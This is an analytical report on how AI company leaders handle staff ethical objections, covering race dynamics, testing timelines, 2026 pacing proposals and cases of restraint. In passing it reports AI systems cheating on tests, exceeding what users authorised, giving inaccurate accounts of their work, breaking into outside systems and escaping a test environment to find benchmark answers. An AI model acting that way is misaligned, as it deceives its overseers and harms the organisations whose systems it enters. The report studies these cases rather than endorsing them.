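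Their 2004 article only made an argument, but they had published a relevant experiment in 1999. Participants played managers in a polluting industry that had agreed to cut its emissions. Some faced a small chance of a small fine for breaking the agreement, and others faced none. The threat of a fine made people less likely to keep the agreement, apparently because they saw the decision as a business one rather than an ethical one. Larger penalties worked better. If this holds for AI companies, regulators should worry about fines that executives can treat as a minor cost of launching.

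Ethical fading doesn't explain the GPT-4o launch very well. The people involved knew they were arguing about safety, and under OpenAI's formal process it was explicitly a safety question. Ethical fading better fits the flattering update of April 2025, when OpenAI described some testers' worries as about tone and style. A manager who hears "tone" may not think of a user with delusions. But those testers may really have been worried about tone, in which case the description didn't hide an ethical concern.

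Ethical fading is hard to prove, because an executive who says she saw only a scheduling problem could be telling the truth or making an excuse. Messages from the time would help. If testers wrote about people getting hurt but the summary that reached the chief executive mentioned only quality and timing, its writers would have removed the ethical question before she saw it.

### Normalisation of deviance

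The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in a booster rocket because the rubber O-rings sealing it didn't work properly in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching at such a low temperature. NASA officials challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

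In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers who let the shuttle launch in 1986 could believe they were following the rules, and that they weren't simply gambling with other people's lives. Engineers had first found damage to the O-rings in 1981. They studied it, decided it was tolerable and kept flying. Each time the damage came back or was somewhat worse, they compared it with their record of successful flights and widened what they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

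The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan had attributed to culture what was really the use of power. The engineers argued against a cold launch rather than accepting it as normal, and managers with a customer to please overruled them. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in writing six months earlier that the joint could cause a loss of life. Perrow's criticism seems right about the evening before the launch, but Vaughan, unlike Perrow, explains why the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when NASA would normally have expected proof that it was safe.

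GPT-4o's launch came too early to be a good example of repeated success making OpenAI complacent, because it was the first big test of the company's new safety framework. Later reports about its testing are more suggestive. In 2024 OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing. In April 2025 eight people, a mix of staff and outside testers, told the Financial Times that they had "just days" for tests that used to take months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one called this "reckless". Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems at OpenAI, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that automating some tests had made them faster.

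A shortened testing schedule that staff had called a mistake in 2024 may have become routine by 2025, as Vaughan would predict. But companies also get better at testing, and a week of automated tests might find more problems than a month of manual ones. OpenAI could check by running both the shorter and longer tests on the same model and counting the serious problems that only the longer tests found. If nobody did this before shortening the tests, a run of trouble-free launches would be weak evidence that the shorter tests are enough, because a model with a rare fault can seem fine for months.

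Whether testers can still change the outcome matters more than how much time they have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR (2026) access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, another version without some of its safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning. METR caught the model cheating on its tests more often than it had caught any public model evaluated with the same setup. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report before publication.

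By then OpenAI was also under outside pressure. The US government asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and have access approved customer by customer, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. In September, shortly before its developer conference, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of failed safety tests. The model had gone beyond what users had authorised and given inaccurate accounts of its work, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*.

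But the pace hadn't returned to that of 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so it had planned only a month or two between the models. In November, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed a legal minimum of ten days' testing, possibly rising to 90, before a company could use a powerful new model even internally.

### Staff silence

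Leaders may underestimate a danger because the people who have noticed it keep quiet. In 2003 Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published a study based on interviews with 40 employees, about 85 percent of whom remembered feeling unable to raise an important concern with a boss at least once. They often feared looking like troublemakers or damaging a relationship, or thought that nothing would change. The study is weak evidence of how often silence hides a serious danger, because the sample was small and the 85 percent included people who had kept quiet only once as well as those who did so every week.

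Staff complained about both GPT-4o and o1, so silence doesn't explain the decisions to release them, at least on the reported facts. Many staff were more afraid to speak to outsiders. The Post's sources feared retaliation, and in June 2024 several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to free their workers from confidentiality agreements so they could warn regulators and the public. Brundage also said OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish.

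People who speak up may also leave. Nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers resigned in the six months before Kahn and colleagues published their article in October 2024. Some remaining employees welcomed the departures, hoping for less conflict without colleagues they considered too academic or too worried about safety. If the more cautious people leave, leaders and staff will disagree less even if the leaders become no more careful.

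The risk that staff will stay silent may have grown since. In October 2026, several safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed said their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI defended its decision, alleging a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, colleagues who don't know the details may decide it's safer to say nothing.

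### Do leaders simply know more?

Leaders might accept more risk because they understand the decision better. A tester may see only her own results, while the chief executive sees everyone's results, the safeguards, the plan for monitoring the model after launch and the potential benefits to users. An OpenAI employee who received the party invitation in 2024 might have been less alarmed if she had known about the fallback plan. Testers are also biased toward caution, because their job is to find faults and they will probably get more blame for missing a danger than for delaying a useful product.

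This explanation deserves to be taken seriously, but it depends on bad news reaching leaders. A chief executive who sees twenty reports may know less about a particular danger than the person who wrote one of them, especially if managers softened that report before passing it on.

A single successful launch can't show that leaders estimated the risk correctly, because a launch with a 5 percent chance of disaster will go well 19 times out of 20. OpenAI's point that hundreds of millions of people used GPT-4o safely in the months after its launch is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

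Recorded forecasts would be much better evidence. Before each launch, a company could ask the leaders and the objectors how likely particular problems were, such as having to withdraw the model within three months. If the leaders really know more, their forecasts should be more accurate than the objectors'. If the leaders gave 40 separate problems a 5 percent chance each, about two should happen. If eight did, the leaders were almost certainly overconfident, because the chance of eight or more would be below one in a thousand if their forecasts were accurate and the problems were independent. Catastrophes are too rare to score this way, and a leader who predicts minor failures well might still predict major ones badly.

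Companies could also show the objectors everything the leaders had seen and ask whether they still object. If most changed their minds, the disagreement was about information. If they agreed with the leaders about the probabilities but still wanted to stop, it was about how much risk to accept, or how much the benefits were worth.

Better information should sometimes make leaders more cautious than their staff, because they will occasionally learn of a danger that a team has missed. A record of the launches leaders stopped against their staff's advice would therefore be as useful as a record of the objections they overruled. If every disagreement ended in a launch, better information would be unlikely to fully explain why leaders accepted more risk.

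Finally, researchers could compare decisions made just before a rival's launch with decisions made at other times. If leaders accept worse test results just before a rival's launch, they are probably responding to the competition rather than to better evidence about the danger. Researchers could start by comparing OpenAI's approval records with the dates of Google's launches.

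## The argument that holding back would make things worse

A chief executive can agree with her testers about a danger and still go ahead because she thinks stopping would leave the world worse off. Nate Soares, president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticises this defence in his post *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He writes that AI leaders admit a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, then say they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors.

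Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made the case at length in two essays on the pace of AI. It comes down to four premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. If we stopped, a less careful developer would take our place.
3. Being at the front lets us make everyone's AI safer.
4. That benefit is larger than the risk we add by taking part.

A leader needs the first and the last. The other two are the usual reasons for believing the last.

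### Would somebody else build it?

For a company acting alone, the first premise is plausible. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that if one company paused while the others continued, it could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Investors also have a lot of money at stake in moving fast. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

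Dave Karpf, who has analyzed tech executives' manifestos for years, disagrees. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable.

The premise also overlooks timing. Somebody will probably build very powerful AI eventually, but it doesn't follow that somebody would build it just as soon if a leading company slowed down. Amodei himself wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on safety research. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but that this is no longer true.

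Amodei can reply that one company can't buy that extra time alone, and that an authoritarian state might use it to catch up. This is a good answer for one company but a weaker one for the leading companies together, since several of their leaders now say publicly that they want to slow down. Bitter rivals have also checked on each other before. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

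The second premise is that less careful companies would gain if a careful one stopped. Its customers, researchers and chips would probably go to its competitors, and some of these companies, such as xAI with its tiny safety team, do seem less careful.

But a rival wouldn't replace the company completely. Very few companies can train the most advanced models, and each one that succeeds encourages investors to fund another. With one fewer competitor, the rest would have less reason to hurry.

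Each leader also judges how careful his own company is, and most people would judge themselves kindly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic because he considered Anthropic more cautious. He resigned in September 2026 and said that neither company was "acting responsibly", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and eventually found four incidents in which its models had got into real organisations' systems without permission.

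The second premise holds if Anthropic is safer than whoever would replace it, even if it isn't safe. Amodei says incidents elsewhere in the industry, including Anthropic's, were less severe than OpenAI's. Anthropic did look for its own incidents, but a company that searches harder will also find more, so counting incidents is a poor way to compare companies. A fair comparison would need the same outsiders to examine each company in the same way.

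### Does being at the front help?

Amodei calls his third premise the "Race to the Top". He says many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, but a more public example supports it. When Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access, Sam Altman quickly said OpenAI would do something similar, and OpenAI let in its first embedded assessors in November.

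Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that while Anthropic tries to lead a race to the top, it must also race to build superintelligence to stay in front, which pushes its rivals to do the same. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also says a company can start a race to the top without leading, though with less force. This weakens the case for being first. Rivals can also copy bad examples, such as Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause.

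Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree more deeply about whether careful work is enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts the rest of his claim without arguing for it, and considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, has said that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making it reliably do what people intend. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, he puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. If nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, getting rivals to copy Anthropic's precautions might not help much.

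### Does the benefit exceed the added risk?

An example with invented numbers shows what the fourth premise depends on. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20 percent if a particular company stays out of the race. If the company joins, it has a one-in-three chance of building the decisive system first, and its system would carry a 10 percent risk. If its rivals behave as before, the total risk falls to about 17 percent (a third of 10 plus two-thirds of 20), so joining seems justified.

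Suppose the extra competition makes the rivals hurry, and their risk rises from 20 to 25 percent. The total risk is then back at 20 percent, so the careful company has not reduced it. If the company's good example instead cuts the rivals' risk to 15 percent, the total falls to about 13 percent. The company's effect on its rivals can therefore matter more than its own care, and it is much harder to measure. Amodei's stories about recruits are evidence of a good influence, but nobody has shown that this influence outweighs the acceleration he admits to.

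Even a company that did lower the total risk would be imposing some of the remaining risk on people who never agreed to it. Soares says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone because you can do it more safely than others, but he has no doubt that anyone who tries has "an even greater responsibility" to do everything possible to change the circumstances. This seems right, because the excuse depends on there being no way for everyone to stop together, so a leader who relies on it ought to be trying hard to create one.

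### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to explain why companies might take risks that none of them wants. A journal version appeared in *AI and Society* in 2016.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

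A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and that all of them have chosen the same safety level, s. One team considers cutting its safety slightly, by ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing, because the team gets s on average if it wins and s(1 − e) if a rival does. The higher chance of winning therefore raises its expected payoff by εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes its own AI more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n.

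The team keeps cutting as long as the gain is larger than the cost, and so do the others. They stop when the two are equal, at:

s = μ / (en)

If μ is at least as large as en, no team cuts safety. But with five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. All five would be better off if they all chose total safety, but then any one of them could gain by cutting safety a little.

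The table applies the model's formulas to three races, all with μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster: 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each has a smaller chance of winning safely and so less to lose by cutting corners. This doesn't hold when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

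More surprisingly, knowing about capabilities makes things worse, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team can maintain a safety level of only its lead divided by e. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to drop its own precautions and overtake. The leader can be completely safe only if it is far ahead. This partly supports Amodei's wish to be at the front, but only if the lead is large.

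AI companies publish their test scores, so they are probably closest to the bottom row. But the result is only about knowing how capable rivals are, and it gives companies no reason to hide how safe their models are.

Teams can't drop out in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but its formulas can show what might happen if one did. In the top row of the last column, a team that stays in the race has an expected payoff of 0.48. If it leaves, the other four choose total safety, and it gets 0.50 from their success, so dropping out is slightly better even for a selfish team. With e = 1, it would get nothing by leaving, so it would stay, even though leaving would cut the risk from 60 to 50 percent. Whether a leader should hold back may therefore depend on how much they mind someone else winning.

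The result depends heavily on the assumptions that one team wins everything, that precautions always slow a team down, and that teams choose once and cannot make agreements. If skill matters more than corner-cutting, the danger shrinks. In the five-team race with no information and e = 1, raising μ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested that AI might need some safety to be useful, and proposed adding a government regulator to the model. A regulator who punished skimping on safety could change the result completely.

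The teams also differ only in capability, not in how conscientious they are, so the model can't be used to test the claim that a less careful developer would replace a careful one. It is more useful for explaining why several well-meaning companies might all move faster than any of them thinks wise.

### What leaders asked for in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter about AI that automates AI research. They said that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing this research.

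The signers wanted the option of slowing down later and didn't ask anyone to stop immediately. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so this wasn't simply a protest by staff against their bosses. The practical details were unclear. One commentator quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* thought the proposal avoided some of the problems with a pause but had "no idea" how to carry it out or how to measure a speed limit.

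Amodei went further on 12 September, four days after Coxon accused both of his former employers of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they make models more capable, because AI had begun to speed up AI development and the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He proposed placing evaluators inside every leading company, then setting common standards and limits among companies in democracies, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

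Altman said he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work. President Trump, by contrast, said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen", and that he wanted the US to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September to police themselves.

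On 30 November Amodei proposed laws that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside companies. The laws would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and said complying with the rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued.

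He still opposed a general pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last of these. He did not say what evidence would change his mind, which leaves outsiders with less to hold him to.

The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for companies to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

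### Critics who doubt the plea

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

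*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They include both Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The Center also alleges that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and lobbied to weaken safety bills, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026).

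Twelve days later Amodei acknowledged "many mistakes" but said that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy". He said the company had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks this is only sometimes true. The charge about self-improvement is hard to dismiss because investors had just put more than $81 billion into a company whose chief executive says self-improving AI should be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

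David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, attacked Amodei from the other side. He called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that a large company with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits, but businesses that build many small custom models can't.

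Sacks is right about fixed costs, but lawmakers could largely avoid the problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models. Amodei's support for stricter state laws and for lawsuits also looks like an odd way to protect Anthropic, since both would expose it to more legal risk. A better reason for suspicion is that making every company wait 60 to 90 days between models may help the company leading at the start stay ahead. But a rule that helps Anthropic can still be a good one, so Congress should judge it by whether it would make Anthropic and its rivals safer.

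### Plea or override?

A chief executive who warns about AI in general doesn't override an objection just by carrying on, since he can't halt the whole industry. But he can halt his own company's next training run. If a researcher tells him that this run could produce a model nobody can control, and he goes ahead, replying only that a competitor would do it anyway, he has overridden the objection, even if his reply justifies the decision.

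Asking for laws doesn't resolve the objection either, at least until the laws exist. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. A chief executive can sincerely want Congress to restrain him and still override a member of his staff.

The best test of Amodei's sincerity is the steps he can take without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic brought in outside evaluators and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, which counts in his favour, but it also dropped the promise to pause, which counts against him. The public warnings also make it harder for any of these leaders to claim later that they did not know AI could be dangerous.

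Some employees may already be making more specific objections. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who say that AI's power is outgrowing human control dangerously fast. According to VandeHei and Allen, many employees at the two companies believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and some want to stop training new ones. If those employees have told their chief executives what could go wrong with a particular model, releasing it without dealing with the danger would override their objections, however often the chief executives have asked for regulation.

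## Decisions in which the objection prevailed

In April 2026 Anthropic's leaders decided that a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous to sell to the public. A list of only the cases in which leaders overrode objections would miss decisions like this and make every AI leader look reckless. But restraint is hard to interpret, because companies delay and limit products for many reasons. Evidence that an objection prevailed has to show that somebody raised it and that the leader would otherwise have gone ahead.

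### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic was worried that its model Mythos Preview could be used for hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws that software makers hadn't known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also took complete control of a machine by combining several flaws in the core software that runs most of the world's servers.

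These abilities can help attackers break in as well as help defenders find and fix flaws. Anthropic therefore gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. They could use the model only for security work.

Anthropic says in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, that its decision to restrict access to the model did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had concluded that the catastrophic risks the policy covers were still low. Its leaders deserve credit for going further than the policy required, but the policy wouldn't have stopped a less cautious chief executive from selling the model to everyone.

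Anthropic promised its partners up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The free use probably cost it less than $100 million, because that figure is based on the price customers would pay. Anthropic also gave up any revenue from a general release, at least for a while. On 9 June it launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction therefore gave defenders about two months' head start.

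Publicity might also explain the decision, since a company that calls its model too powerful to release is advertising it. Project Glasswing also introduced the model to some of the world's largest companies, which would have to pay once the free use ran out. But the danger was at least partly real. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that the model was much better in practice at finding them. The software developer Simon Willison also thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

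The restriction also concentrated power in one barely regulated company and gave thieves a much stronger reason to steal the model, as Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* points out. This is a good argument for outside oversight of Anthropic but a poor one for a general release, which would have let the same people use the model without stealing it.

Neither the announcement nor the system card's account of the release decision mentions an employee who opposed a wider release or an executive who wanted one. Anthropic's leaders may have agreed from the start. If so, the case is good evidence that they can hold back a valuable product, but it doesn't show how they treat a colleague who disagrees with them.

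### Moonshot removes hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, faced a harder version of the same problem in October 2026. Its Kimi models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. Moonshot can't monitor those users or recall the downloaded copies, so it had to make the model less dangerous before releasing it.

According to Moonshot's account, as summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at hacking as training went on. It traced this to security material in the model's general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

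The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software. For each flaw, the model received the program and its source code, along with a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
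| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the new model still gained almost 48 points over Kimi K3, compared with the 57 it would have gained without the removal, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The removal doesn't seem to have hurt ordinary coding much. The released model scored 65.7 percent on one coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent.

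Moonshot said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). In other words, it didn't want its free model to be better at hacking than the best models, open or closed. It also argued that open models help defenders, for example by letting more organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review.

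The UK government's AI Security Institute later tested the released model on simulated company networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the whole attack on one small network in three of ten attempts. Claude Mythos 5, a model from June to which Anthropic restricts access, did so in two of ten, but these are too few attempts to show which is better. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. Neither model broke into the hardest network. The networks had no human defenders, so a real company might have stopped some of these attacks.

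Moonshot seems to have kept to its principle, because other companies already had stronger models. But the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Kimi as the first open-weight model to reach this level. A criminal whom Anthropic would block gains nothing from a stronger closed model, but Kimi is much more capable than anything they could previously download. Moonshot's principle has the same weakness as the clauses about rivals in other companies' safety frameworks, because it lets the limit rise whenever somebody else builds something more dangerous.

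There is no published account of anyone at Moonshot objecting to the release of a model that was good at hacking. If someone did object, the removal met that objection only in part.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense in early 2026 was about how a customer could use a product it already had, unlike the Mythos and Kimi cases, in which the company decided how much of its own product to hold back. The department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, and later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic was willing to do military work but refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

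Amodei wrote in a public statement on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for either purpose, but that a supplier shouldn't restrict the military's lawful use of its tools. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that also threatened its sales to other military contractors. Anthropic sued.

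This case is the strongest evidence in this report that a leader would accept a penalty to keep an ethical limit, because Amodei refused even though the government had spelled out the penalty in advance. He may have had other motives. If he had given in, Anthropic could have lost some of the researchers and customers who chose it for its principles. His objection to autonomous weapons was also partly practical, since he argued that today's models aren't reliable enough for them.

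Amodei was both the leader and the objector here, so the dispute is weak evidence of whether he listens to his staff. Holding firm on one limit also doesn't predict holding firm on another, since Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause two days before his statement.

### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from that December. The feature still hadn't launched the following September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that OpenAI had postponed it repeatedly and no longer had a launch date.

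One objection to this plan was that the feature depends on keeping children out, which age checks might not do reliably. OpenAI has been working on systems that estimate a user's age, but a system that mistook only 5 percent of minors for adults would let in 50,000 of every million minors who tried. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's outside advisers on wellbeing had opposed the plan.

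It is less clear that the objection stopped the launch. When OpenAI postponed the feature that month, it said it wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users and needed more time to get the experience right. The extra time could be for better age checks, but competing priorities would have delayed a harmless feature too. OpenAI also hadn't given up the idea, which it defends by arguing that adults should be free to choose. The objectors have got the result they wanted so far, but perhaps because of OpenAI's other priorities. If OpenAI launches the feature, its published error rates for age checks would show whether it had dealt with the danger.

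### Restraint before and after outside pressure

A leader who withdraws a product after a scandal may be responding to the scandal, but one who stops a launch before outsiders know about the danger has probably responded to something inside the company. Judging from the public record, the Mythos restriction was the second kind of decision.

Two later limits on Anthropic's models may be sensible, but they are not good evidence of what the company would have done if left alone. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. In December Anthropic blocked all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption. By then, according to Martin, the National Security Agency had reportedly been urging AI companies to rein in such work.

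In February 2019, OpenAI voluntarily withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive text. It released progressively larger versions over the following months and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and they could make the same accusation about Mythos.

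OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update after users complained, and xAI limited Grok's image tools after a public outcry. Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters following damaging press reports, more than a year after staff had asked for a way to turn the AI off. When a company follows its staff's advice only after a scandal, it may still have overridden their objection when it first refused.

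Moonshot's case falls in between. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot released its model a week after China proposed export controls on AI hacking tools. It must have removed the data before training the model, so it probably started removing it before the proposal became public, though it may have known that rules were coming. Constantin adds that Moonshot was already under scrutiny because Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

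OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before launch because it failed safety tests, but this was a few months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic announced its six-week delay in November, less than two weeks after more than 1,000 people began signing a statement that called it unsafe. Both pressure and honest concern can motivate such decisions, since a leader who has just been through a scandal may take the next warning more seriously. Restraint is stronger evidence of honest concern when outsiders would not have found out if the company had gone ahead.

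### Why nobody knows the rate of overrides

Counting known cases doesn't show how often leaders override the ethical objections that reach them, because an override is much more likely to become public than a decision in the objectors' favor. Overrides can lead to injuries, lawsuits and angry former employees. A quietly postponed launch hurts nobody and gives reporters little to investigate.

Public cases can greatly overstate how often leaders override ethical objections. Suppose staff object to 200 decisions on ethical grounds, and leaders override the objection in 40 of them and accept it in the other 160. If half of the overrides become public but only 5 percent of the other decisions do, the public will learn of 20 overrides and 8 decisions in which the objection prevailed. Overrides would then make up 71 percent of the public cases but only 20 percent of all the contested decisions.

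| | Overrides | Objectors get their way | Share that are overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contested decisions | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| Decisions the public hears about | 20 | 8 | 71% |

Leaders override objections one time in five, but even a careful reader who knew all 28 public cases would conclude that they usually do so. Finding more cases in the same way wouldn't help, because the larger sample would have the same bias.

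The size of the error depends on how much more likely an override is to become public than another decision. In this example, it is ten times as likely, so a true ratio of one override to four other decisions appears as ten to four, or 71 percent overrides. If an override were only twice as likely to become public, the same 71 percent would mean a true rate of about 56 percent. If it were 30 times as likely, the true rate would be about 8 percent. Nobody knows the real figure, so the public record is compatible with leaders overriding most objections or very few.

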